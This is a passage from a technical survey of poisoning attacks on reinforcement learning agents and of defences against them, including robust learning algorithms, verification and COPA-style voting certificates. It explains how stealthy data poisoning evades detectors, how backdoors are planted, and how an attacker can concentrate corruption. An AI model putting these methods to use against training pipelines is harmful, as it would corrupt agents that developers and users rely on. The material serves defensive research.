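If attacks are repeated, the defender can learn which assumptions work. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, model this as a game. In each round, the attacker chooses a setting for the attack, such as its margin, and the defender chooses one for the defence. The defender computes a policy from the poisoned rewards and then learns the policy's true score. The attacker sees the policy and the defender's rule for choosing settings, and can change rewards without limit. This attacker adapts to the defence, unlike the learner-aware attacker that Zhang and colleagues studied, which adapted to the victim's Q-table.

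The defender uses Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks settings at random and gradually favours those that have scored well. Over T rounds, its total score falls short of the best fixed setting's by order √T, so a hundred times as many rounds makes the average shortfall per round about ten times smaller. Nika and colleagues proved that no defence can improve on √T if the true rewards may change in the worst possible way between rounds. If the rewards come from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm reduces the shortfall to order T^(1/3), T^(1/4) or log T, depending on how smoothly the attacker's strategy changes. Defences that don't account for how the attack works can have a shortfall proportional to T.

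These results compare the defender only with the best setting of the same defence. If every setting fails, as with the decoy, a small shortfall does not show that the defence works. The defender also needs to learn its true score after every round, which requires feedback that the attacker cannot alter.

### Checking rewards against a trusted source

A defender with access to trustworthy rewards may be able to use them sparingly. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) studies this in bandits, tasks without states where the agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions. No bandit algorithm can withstand an attacker who may change rewards without limit, so the paper lets the agent check the true reward for the action it has just taken. Checking every time would make the attack harmless but is usually impractical. The paper examines how few checks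 will keep the agent's total loss over T rounds to order log T, the best achievable rate.

If the agent knows roughly how far apart the actions' average rewards are, on the order of log T checks are enough. It tries each action that many times, checks every reward, and then always takes the action with the best average. The chance of choosing the wrong action can be as low as about 1/T, and later false rewards have no effect because the agent has stopped learning from rewards.

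An RL agent cannot stop learning so soon because it has many states to learn about, but random checks can still reveal an attack. At the 0.03% poisoning rate that was enough for Q-Incept in Q\*bert, a check of 10,000 random steps would have about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned step. At BadRL's lowest poisoning rate of 0.002%, the same chance would require about 150,000 checks, which is still only 1.5% of a ten-million-step training run. The checks work only if the defender can obtain the true reward independently, and they miss any poisoned step whose recorded reward happens to be correct.

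### Falsified transitions and learned world models

A transition is harder to check than a reward because the next state may consist of hundreds of numbers, with many plausible values. False transitions are especially dangerous to agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents SWAAP, an attack on such agents.

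The main victim, TD-MPC2, uses its world model to simulate 512 plans, each three steps long, and carries out the first action of the best one. The developer trains the model on a million clean transitions and later updates it with 5,000 new ones. The attacker can replace the recorded next state in up to 10% of the new transitions, but cannot change the current states, actions or rewards. In the main tests, the attacker also knows the model's weights and how the developer updates it.

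The attacker first searches for a world model that predicts the environment fairly accurately but leads the planner to choose bad actions. The attacker then selects the 500 transitions that differ most from this model's predictions and changes their next states so that ordinary training moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. A penalty keeps each false state about as far from the true one as the clean model's usual prediction error. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker prioritises stealth over damage.

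The table shows five of the twelve tasks in the main comparison, where α is 0.99 for Humanoid-Walk and 0.9 for the others. Prediction error is relative to the size of the true next state.

| Task | Return, clean | Return, random changes | Return, SWAAP | Prediction error, clean | Prediction error, SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Dog-Run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 5.2% | 6.4% |
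| Cheetah-Run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Pen-Twirl | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 8.0% | 17.1% |

SWAAP lowered the return by 4% to 25% across all twelve tasks. In two of them, including Push, random changes lowered it more. The attack was much stronger when the attacker gave up a little stealth. With α at 0.9, the Humanoid-Walk return fell to 521, although results varied widely between episodes. The return was 844 when the attacker altered 1% of the transitions and 242 when they altered 30%.

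A poisoned model can also do more harm when the planner looks further ahead, because prediction errors accumulate over a plan. In a small test on Humanoid-Walk with 1,024 possible plans, the attack reduced the return from 875 to 656 with three-step plans and from 812 to 87 with six-step plans.

Hu and colleagues tested a detector that compares each recorded next state with a clean model's prediction. It adds up the unusually large errors along a trajectory and flags the trajectory if the running total passes a threshold.

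| Task | α | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 40% | 6% |
| Push | 0.9 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

The detector did little better than chance with α at 0.9. The Humanoid-Walk test used only ten poisoned and ten clean trajectories, so each trajectory accounts for 10% of its group. Still, the result is unsurprising because the attacker designed the false states to produce normal prediction errors.

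The training-time defence, TRIM, made the damage worse. It repeatedly ranks the transitions by how far they are from the clean model's predictions and trains only on the closest 80%. On Humanoid-Walk, the return under attack was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed clean transitions and kept the poisoned ones. Even if TRIM kept every poisoned transition, their share would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. That seems too little to explain the drop, since the return was still 317 when the attacker altered 20% of the transitions. TRIM may also have removed the clean transitions that the model could have learned most from.

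Two simpler checks may be more useful. One tests whether the next state in each record of a trajectory matches the current state in the following record. The basic attack breaks this match, but Hu and colleagues built a version that changes both copies of the state so that they still agree. It altered 5% of the transitions and reduced the Humanoid-Walk return to 784, so the check limits the attack but does not stop it.

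The developer can also test the updated model on fresh, trusted transitions. Hu and colleagues regard monitoring as a late defence because the agent may do harm before anyone notices, but a developer could run this test before deployment. In Push, the model's prediction error more than doubled after the attack, which should be easy to notice. In Dog-Walk, it rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, but the attack also reduced the return by only 6%.

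## Learning algorithms that tolerate corrupted data

Filtering requires deciding which records are false. A robust learning algorithm can avoid that decision by keeping all the data and limiting how much any small part of it can change the result. Suppose a dataset holds ten rewards for the same action in the same state, nine of them 1 and the tenth changed by an attacker to −100. The mean is −9.1, so an agent that averages its rewards will avoid the action. The median is 1. Changing the tenth reward to −1,000 would lower the mean to −99.1 but leave the median at 1.

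Robust statistics studies estimates of this kind, which a few bad values cannot move far. These estimates can mislead an agent even when the data is clean. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, its median reward is 0, but the agent needs the average, which is 1. Robust estimates also don't remove all of the attacker's influence. If all true rewards are 0 or 1, an attacker who changes a tenth of them from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.1, and the false 1s are indistinguishable from the true ones.

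### How errors spread

In RL, one wrong value estimate affects many others, because the Bellman update adds the next state's estimated value to the reward and the result feeds into the values of earlier actions. If every step of a ten-step episode adds an error of 0.1, the value of the first state is wrong by 1. A false next state causes the same kind of harm as a false reward, because it changes the value that the agent adds. Taking a robust average of only the rewards therefore doesn't protect the agent.

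The data are also divided among many states and actions, so an attacker can concentrate the corruption on a few of them. Suppose 10,000 records cover 100 state-action pairs evenly, and the attacker can alter 1% of the records. Spreading the changes evenly would put one false record in each pair, which would barely affect a median. But if the attacker replaces all 100 records of a single pair, no estimator can recover that pair's true value.

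### Robust regression inside value iteration

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an offline agent can learn from corrupted data. Their attacker inspects the clean dataset and replaces any share ε of the records with arbitrary ones. The task is a linear MDP with d features and episodes of H steps.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it adds the estimated value of the next state to each recorded reward, then uses robust regression to fit a weight for each feature. It can also subtract a penalty from the Q-values of actions that the data cover poorly. Finally, it limits the Q-values to the possible range and picks the action with the highest Q-value. Any robust regression method with a suitable error guarantee works. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human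 Feedback* (2024) reuses the algorithm to learn from corrupted preferences.

How much return the agent loses depends on how well the data cover the task. With full coverage, the loss has one part that shrinks as the dataset grows and another that does not:

constant × (σ + H) · H² · ε / ξ

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, and ξ measures how well the data cover the least explored combination of features. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the bound allows a permanent loss of at least order H³dε. This is a weak guarantee. With ten steps, ten features and 0.1% false records, H³dε is 10, which is the highest possible return for an episode if the reward at each step is at most 1.

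Real datasets seldom cover everything, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the agent with any policy that the data cover. When the states and actions can be listed in a table, they divide the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair by that pair's share of the data, and call the largest ratio κ. If a policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the records, κ is at least 10. The bound on the permanent loss is then of order H²d√(κε) when the noise is small. Because of the square root, cutting ε to a quarter only halves the bound.

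### Damage that no algorithm can avoid

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably keep the loss below order dHε in every linear MDP, whatever policy collected the data. For example, if a task has 100 state-action pairs, at least one of them accounts for no more than 1% of the records. An attacker who can alter 0.2% of the dataset can concentrate the changes on that pair, making at least a fifth of its data false and shifting its average reward by 0.2.

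If an action's recorded average reward is 0.6, its true average may be 0.6 or 0.4. If another action's average reward is 0.5, the agent loses 0.1 per step in one of the two cases, whichever action it prefers. The argument holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and never sees the dataset. It also explains why the bound depends on the number of features, d. In ordinary robust estimation, the unavoidable error need not grow with the number of dimensions, but an RL agent must solve many small estimation problems, and the attacker can choose which one to corrupt. Once d reaches 1/ε, the bound rules out any useful guarantee.

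When coverage is poor, the algorithm must also know ε, the fraction of corrupted data, to set its penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this requirement. For example, medical records might show that 1% of patients had treatment A and all recovered, while half of those on treatment B recovered. A is better if the records are clean, but if an attacker altered 1% of them, A may have failed every time. An algorithm that reliably learns from clean data has to choose A, so if A always fails, patients get no chance of recovery instead of the 50% chance they would have had with B. An online agent could check by trying A again. The defence by Banihashem and colleagues had a similar weakness, since it needed to know a limit on the attacker's margin.

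### Learning from corrupted experience online

Online agents can collect more data about actions they are unsure about, but the attacker may corrupt those data too. *Corruption Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for this problem that runs several layers of learning in parallel. The most cautious layers learn from only a small random share of the episodes, so they receive little corrupted data.

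The algorithm works without an estimate of how much data is corrupted, but it tolerates only a little corruption. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tabular version can handle false rewards and transitions in a fraction of order 1/√T of its experience, where T measures the length of training. If T is a million, that is about 0.1%, ignoring constants. The version for linear MDPs tolerates only order T^(−3/4), or about 0.003%, though Zhang and colleagues note that their own penalty would raise this to 0.1%. Even these limits assume an attacker who fixes the false data in advance.

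Robust policy-gradient algorithms can tolerate corruption in a constant share of the data. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the best Q-values. Zhang and colleagues describe one such algorithm that loses order √(κε) when the attacker alters a share ε of rewards and transitions, even if the attacker reacts to the agent and the agent does not know ε. However, someone has to supply an exploration policy that already visits the important states, and κ depends on how well that policy covers them. This is demanding because finding such a policy is much of the work in a hard task.

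*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a robust version of LSVI-UCB that takes the corruption level as an input. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used LSVI-UCB to show that some tasks resist attacks that use little corruption.

### Giving uncertain records less weight

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures the total size of the corruption, ζ, instead of counting false records, which treats a tiny change and a huge one alike. ζ is the sum, over all steps of n episodes, of how far the attacker's changes to rewards and transitions move the result of the Bellman update. In this setting the attacker acts during data collection, so one false transition can change the rest of an episode.

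The defence divides each record's squared error by a number σ², which in this method has nothing to do with reward noise:

σ² = max(1, uncertainty / α)

A record's uncertainty is high if two functions can fit the whole dataset about equally well but disagree about that record. In a table, it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of similar records. If α is 0.1, a record in a group of 100 similar ones keeps its full weight in the first round, while a record in a group of four gets a fifth. Because the weights affect the uncertainties, the algorithm recalculates both until no σ² more than doubles between rounds. The procedure stops a few unusual records from controlling estimates that many other states depend on, without checking whether those records are false.

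In a linear MDP with well-explored data, the loss is of order Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n, on a scale where the highest possible return is 1. The first term is the usual loss from limited data, and the second is the loss from corruption, for which Ye and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of order dζ/n. With 10 features (d), 10,000 episodes (n) and a total corruption (ζ) of 100, the second term is about 0.1. The loss shrinks towards zero as n grows if ζ grows more slowly than n, but a constant share of corrupted records leaves a permanent loss.

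Ye and colleagues contrast this linear dependence on corruption with the square root in the earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favours the newer bound, because its simple formula assumes that the data cover every feature well, and under that assumption the earlier bound is linear too. The theorem of Ye and colleagues also requires the agent to know ζ. The loss of the online method they built on, from *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022), likewise grows linearly with total corruption.

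For deep RL, Ye and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among ten Q-networks and tuned α as a setting. They compared the weighted agent, UWMSG, with the same algorithm without weights, MSG, on three simulated robots. With random corruption of rewards or transitions, the average return was about 2,890 with weights and 1,730 without. When they also included data they label adversarial, the overall improvement was 104%, ranging from about 29% on Hopper to 195% on Half-Cheetah. They do not specify in the main text whether the adversarial changes targeted UWMSG or another agent, so the gain does not show that the method withstands an attacker who knows about the weights.

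### When there are more features than data

All these bounds grow with the number of features, which makes them useless when features outnumber the recorded episodes. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) studies tasks in which only s of the d features matter and the agent doesn't know which. The attacker can alter a share ε of the trajectories.

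With full coverage, robust value iteration still works, and its permanent loss is of order H³s√ε/ξ. With data that cover only the best policy, the standard analysis fails. Value iteration chooses its policy after estimating the Q-values, so to be safe it has to subtract a large enough penalty from the estimate for every state and action. Because the relevant features are unknown, each penalty must allow for the worst small set of features. Tran and colleagues showed that these penalties can become so large that the guarantee is worthless, even on clean data.

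They avoid this with an actor-critic method, in which an actor proposes a policy and a critic evaluates it. Because the policy is already fixed, the critic only has to find the lowest value at the starting state that is consistent with the data. The permanent loss is then of order H³√(κsε), with no polynomial dependence on d. This bound requires a regression method that is too slow for large problems. A faster method gives a bound of order H³√(κs) · ε^(1/4). If 1% of the trajectories are false, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is 0.32, so the faster method roughly triples the bound.

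Even then, the critic has to search for a solution that uses at most s features, and Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this. Their result shows that enough information survives the attack, but does not yet provide a practical defence. Like the other theorems here, it bounds the loss of a whole policy in an idealised task, whereas certificates for individual actions apply to a particular trained agent.

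### Robust IQL

These theorems mostly don't cover deep RL. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) first tested existing algorithms on datasets with 30% random corruption of the states, actions, rewards or next states. They then measured each agent's performance in a clean environment. EDAC and MSG, two strong algorithms that use many Q-networks, lost 68.5% and 61.5% of their clean score. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) lost 31.2%. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, lost only 0.4%, but its score was low to begin with.

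IQL is also partly an imitation method. It estimates how much better each recorded action is than usual, then trains the policy to imitate these actions, giving more weight to the better ones. A false Q-value can therefore make IQL imitate the wrong recorded action, but does not push the policy towards actions absent from the data. Yang and colleagues found that this way of training the policy accounts for most of IQL's resilience.

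They also proved that the loss due to corruption is at most of order √(ζ/N), where ζ is again a measure of total corruption and N is the number of records. The constant is so large that if γ is 0.99, the bound is informative only when the average corruption per record is below about 0.0001, even with perfect coverage. The bound also approaches zero for large datasets only if ζ grows more slowly than N, which excludes datasets with a constant 30% of corrupted records. The evidence for IQL at that rate comes from experiments.

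False next states remained a serious problem for IQL, and Yang and colleagues made three changes to it, producing Robust IQL (RIQL). The first rescales the observations so that each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which probably keeps features with a large range from dominating training.

The second change replaces the squared error in Q-learning with the Huber loss:

loss(x) = x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

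Minimising squared error gives a mean, and minimising absolute error gives a median. The Huber loss treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. For the ten rewards at the start of this section, with δ equal to 1, it gives an estimate of 0.89, whether the false reward is −100 or −1,000. The Huber loss helps most against false next states because, as Yang and colleagues found, these produce many extreme values in the Bellman update. Its protection weakens as the poisoning rate rises. If three of the ten rewards are extremely low, the estimate falls to 0.57.

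The third change is to train more Q-networks. IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate. Networks tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so taking the lower estimate gives these records less influence on the policy. When the next states are false, however, it can push the values down indefinitely. RIQL trains three or five networks and uses a low quantile, such as the second-lowest of five, which keeps some of the caution and is more stable. In a test that corrupted all four parts of the data, each at a rate of 20%, removing any of the three changes lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

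The table averages the scores for three simulated robots at a 30% corruption rate. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Corrupted part | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, "adversarial" | RIQL, "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
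| **Average** | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

RIQL is clearly better than IQL, especially when the next states are corrupted. But Yang and colleagues computed the "adversarial" states, actions and next states against an EDAC agent they had trained on clean data, not against RIQL. They searched for the ones to which this agent's Q-networks gave the lowest values, moving each number by at most one standard deviation. For rewards they reversed the sign, a kind of test that Xu, Gumaste and Singh found far too weak.

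The results suggest that the stand-in was a poor guide to RIQL's weaknesses. Random and "adversarial" changes to the states had the same size limit, so an attacker who optimised against RIQL should do at least as much harm as random noise. Yet RIQL scored higher under the "adversarial" changes in two of the three robot tasks, including Walker2D, where it scored 70.0 compared with 28.4 under random noise. Yang and colleagues also chose the number of networks, the quantile and δ separately for each robot and type of corruption, which may explain part of the difference. A real defender couldn't tune for the type of corruption in this way, because they wouldn't know which part of the data was false.

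### Sharpness-aware training

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes how the networks train without changing the loss functions. Xu and Chen suspected that corrupted data lead training to a sharp minimum, where a small change to the network's parameters greatly increases the error. Sharpness-aware minimisation steers training towards flatter regions. At each update, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Xu and Chen applied it only to the network that estimates state values, because it helped most there.

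They corrupted 30% of the data for the same three robots, altering either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Algorithm | Random, standard training | Random, sharpness-aware | "Adversarial", standard training | "Adversarial", sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

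Sharpness-aware training improved IQL's scores in all settings, though nearly half of the gain on "adversarial" data comes from one Hopper test, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with wide variation between runs. RIQL did worse with sharpness-aware training in four of its twelve tests, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent across all settings. On Hopper with "adversarial" changes to all three parts, RIQL's score fell from 60.4 to 49.8. RIQL with standard training did no better than IQL on the randomly corrupted data, so its advantage in the earlier study may not be reliable for these kinds of corruption.

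The "adversarial" changes again came from a stand-in, a baseline agent that Xu and Chen trained separately. Sharpness-aware training also cannot tell false records from true ones. It searches for a flat minimum of the error on the poisoned dataset, and a network at such a minimum may have learned exactly what the attacker wanted.

### Continuing to learn online

Developers often train an agent on existing data and then let it improve through its own experience. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) corrupted the data in both stages. They altered 30% of the existing records and gave each new record a 50% chance of corruption. The agent interacted with an uncorrupted environment, and its experience was corrupted only when stored, as with the malicious buffer that Vyas and colleagues studied.

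He et al. found that a policy trained on corrupted data gives small probabilities to many bad actions. This does little harm in offline tests, where the agent always takes its most probable action. Online, the agent explores by sampling from the policy, so it wastes time trying bad actions. The problem was worse for RIQL than for IQL.

RPEX freezes the offline policy and trains a second one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent usually picks the action with the higher Q-value. RPEX adds a term equal to an action's estimated advantage divided by the probability with which its policy chose it. An action rated 0.5 below average gets a term of −1 if its probability was 0.5, but −50 if its probability was 0.01. Bad actions that the policy rarely proposes therefore become much less likely.

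The table gives average scores over three robots and four types of random corruption.

| Offline algorithm | After offline training | Same algorithm continued online | Two policies | Two policies with RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 44.5 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| RIQL | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

RIQL's average score fell when it continued training online, so its resilience to a corrupted dataset did not extend to corrupted new experience. RPEX raised the average score by about 17 points, but with corrupted states its agent still ended below its offline score on two of the three robots, falling from 78.3 to 73.1 on Hopper and from 32.2 to 30.5 on Walker2D. He et al. also changed some training settings according to the type of corruption, so this defender also has more information than a real one would.

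They also ran an "adversarial" test with false next states during online learning. A pretrained EDAC agent was again the stand-in, and the search used only two gradient descent steps, compared with 100 in the RIQL study. The scores in the table come from random corruption, so they provide no evidence about this attack or a stronger one.

Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Drift Q-Learning* that a newer offline algorithm stays close to its clean-data performance at several noise levels. That may matter to someone with faulty sensors, but noise is not aimed at the agent's weak points, as a poisoning attack can be.

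### What an attacker who knew the algorithm could do

Attacks built for a different agent are still a useful test, because a real attacker may not know which algorithm the victim will use, and false data that harm one agent often harm another. RIQL's scores are reasonable evidence that it resists accidental errors and attacks of this kind, but they do not show how it would fare against an adaptive attacker.

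Such an attacker would probably start by choosing which records to alter. The RIQL and RPEX studies selected them at random, which spreads the poison evenly over the dataset. The attacker in the lower-bound proof instead concentrates on the least-covered state-action pair. At a poisoning rate of 30%, an attacker could replace every record of many important but rare situations, and neither a Huber loss nor a quantile helps when all the relevant data are false. Qiu and colleagues had already shown that an uneven attack usually does more damage than an even one with the same total change.

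The attacker could also make the false records agree with one another. Yang and colleagues justify the Huber loss with a proof that assumes the errors average to zero, but an attacker can push all the errors in the same direction while keeping each one small. The quantile depends on the Q-networks disagreeing about false records, and they may not disagree if the records are consistent. A fair test would optimise the false data against RIQL itself, including its choice of δ and its full set of networks.

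These scores can't be used to detect a backdoor, because they all measure the return in a clean environment, where a backdoored agent is designed to do well. An agent could match RIQL's best score in every column and still respond to a trigger. Gong and colleagues planted backdoors through offline datasets using rewards within the normal range, so a Huber loss would have few extreme rewards to suppress.

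## Certificates that bound what poison can do

Tests of RIQL and similar algorithms cannot rule out a better attack, but a certificate can, within a stated attack budget. Its proof covers every dataset an attacker could produce within that budget, so it holds even if the attacker knows the defence in detail and adapts to it.

A certificate guarantees nothing if the attacker exceeds the budget or changes something the budget doesn't count. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) warns users not to rely on its certificates if an attacker can modify the training algorithm itself. Vyas and colleagues studied an example, a malicious rollout buffer that poisons every training run while the dataset stays clean.

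Unlike the theoretical bounds on robust learning, a certificate is a number that a developer can compute for a particular trained agent.

### Fifty policies and a vote

COPA adapts a method from image classification to offline RL. The developer splits the recorded trajectories into separate parts, trains one policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action. The agent takes the action with the most votes, or the lower-numbered action if there is a tie.

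A hash of each trajectory determines which part it goes into. For Atari games, Wu and colleagues added up all the pixel values in the trajectory and took the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. The result depends only on the trajectory, so adding or removing one trajectory never moves another, and one added trajectory can affect only one policy.

The proof assumes the worst about that policy, namely that a single bad trajectory gives the attacker complete control of its vote. Switching a vote from the winning action to the runner-up reduces the margin by two, so the agent's action is safe from any attack of size K or less, where

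K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 30 of 50 policies choose one action, 14 choose another and 6 choose a third. If the attacker switches eight votes from the first action to the second, the two tie at 22 each. If the first action wins ties, it is still chosen, so K is 8. If the second wins ties, K is 7.

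COPA counts adding or removing a trajectory as one change and replacing a trajectory as two, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. A budget of 8 therefore covers eight added trajectories but only four altered ones. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which states the method for general structured data, notes that counting changed items isn't always a suitable measure. In COPA, altering one reward counts as two changes, the same as rewriting the whole trajectory.

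The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to compute K. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that certificates of this kind hold even if the training data are already poisoned. If the vote on the poisoned data gives K = 8 and the attacker made at most eight changes, the agent would have chosen the same action with the original data. The certificate doesn't guarantee that this action is good.

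Wu and colleagues proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the learning algorithm, because for some algorithms K + 1 changes are enough to switch the action. Real networks may be harder to control with a single trajectory. For classifiers with poisoned labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the networks to measure the worst case for such votes.

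### Voting over several steps

In states where the policies disagree, a few changed votes can switch the action. Wu and colleagues tried to protect these states by adding up the votes from the last few steps.

One of their examples has six policies and two actions. In the current state the vote is 3–3, and the first action wins because ties go to the lower-numbered action. Changing one policy's vote would switch the action, so K is 0. When votes are added up over the last seven states, the first action leads 36–6. An attacker who controls two policies across all seven states can cut this lead to 22–20, but would need a third to reverse it, so K rises to 2.

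In another version, the agent picks the number of steps with the largest average margin, so poisoned policies can also change how many steps it counts. In the same example, K is only 1.

Voting over several steps assumes that the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. When an agent has to brake suddenly, its policies' votes from earlier steps may outnumber their current votes to brake.

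### From actions to total reward

A certificate for one action applies only to the state the agent is in when it acts. If poisoning changes an earlier action, the agent may never reach that state, in which case the certificate doesn't cover what the agent does. Ghitu and Wicker describe the same problem in language models, where changing one word alters the probabilities of all later words.

Wu and colleagues therefore search through the possible consequences of poisoning. They start with the unpoisoned episode and find the smallest budget at which the attacker could change any action in it. At each affected state, they work out every action the attacker could cause, follow each one in a simulator, and repeat the process in the new states. The lowest total reward on any path is the certified minimum for that budget. They then raise the budget and extend the search.

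In the example with 30, 14 and 6 votes, suppose the leading action wins all ties. The search follows one action up to a budget of 8, and two from a budget of 9. It must also follow the third from a budget of 13, when that action can lead by 19 votes to 17. So causing a particular action can take more poison than causing any change. Ghitu and Wicker use this difference to certify that poisoning cannot make a language-model agent issue a specific harmful command to a software tool. Some of their certificates hold when the attacker alters up to 0.5% of the dataset.

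With voting over several steps, finding exactly which actions are possible is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. COPA instead uses a list that may include some impossible actions. The resulting minimum is still valid but may be lower than necessary.

The search works only if the actions are discrete, the starting state is fixed and each action always has the same result. Wu and colleagues suggested handling random environments by sampling the possible next states, but did not test this. The number of paths can also grow exponentially with the length of the episode, so they searched only the first 400 steps of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and the first 75 of Breakout. An unpoisoned agent scores just 4 points in those steps of Freeway and 2 in those of Breakout. They searched the full 30-step episode of Highway, a driving simulation.

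### How much poison COPA tolerates

The table gives results for 50 policies trained with DQN. The budgets are averages of K over all steps, and the scores are for unpoisoned data.

| Task | Score, one ordinary policy | Score, vote on current step | Score, vote over four steps | Budget, current step | Budget, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
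| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

The budget depends far more on the task than on the voting method. In Freeway, the agent moves forward at most steps, so the policies largely agree. The average budget is about two-thirds of the maximum of 25, which is reached only when the vote is unanimous. In Breakout, the paddle often has to change direction, and the policies disagree so much that two or three added trajectories could change a typical action.

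Counting votes over four steps helped slightly in Freeway and did harm elsewhere. In Highway, the agent changed its action at 26% of steps instead of 56%, and its score fell by more than half. Counting votes this way also did not raise the average budget.

The loss from voting on the current step is harder to judge. In Breakout, the score fell by more than a third, but the ordinary policy's scores had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 runs. There was no loss in Highway.

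Using more policies raises the maximum budget, which is always about half the number of policies, but leaves less data to train each one. Going from 30 to 50 policies raised the average budget from 9.9 to 16.8 in Freeway and from 1.1 to 2.1 in Breakout, and the scores did not fall. But both datasets are large (121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout), so each of the 50 policies still had thousands of trajectories to train on.

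For any single state, the budget was at most about 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout. Budgets this small may be enough against an outsider who slips a few recordings into a shared collection, but they offer no protection against someone who publishes the whole dataset. Gong and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the records at random, which in a dataset of long trajectories would affect nearly every trajectory and therefore every policy.

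Running the vote is also slow. With the version that chooses its own number of steps, an episode of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 seconds in Breakout, compared with 2.5 and 2.0 seconds for one ordinary policy. In principle, training need not take much more computation, since each policy has less data to learn from. In these Atari experiments, however, each of the 50 policies trained for as many steps as the ordinary one.

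### Certificates from noisy training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that limits the influence of each record by adding noise during training instead of splitting the data. The defence relies on differential privacy, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Because the technique ensures that any single record has little effect on the result, it also limits the effect of a poisoned record.

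Neural networks learn through many small updates. At each update, the developer draws a random sample of the data and calculates how each transition would change the network. The developer shrinks any change above a fixed size, combines the changes, and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. This limits the effect of altering a single transition. To limit the effect of altering a whole trajectory, the developer calculates one combined change per trajectory, then applies the same shrinking and noise. These are separate training procedures, so each certificate covers a budget of either transitions or trajectories.

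The basic guarantee compares training on any two datasets D and D′ that differ by no more than the budget:

Pr[outcome | D′] ≤ e^ε · Pr[outcome | D] + δ

An outcome can be anything that depends on the trained policy, such as a preference for braking in a certain state. δ is a small allowance for rare failures, and ε measures how far poisoning can shift the probabilities. More noise lowers ε, and a larger poisoning budget raises it. The guarantee depends on the noise being random, so it holds only if the attacker does not know the noise in advance.

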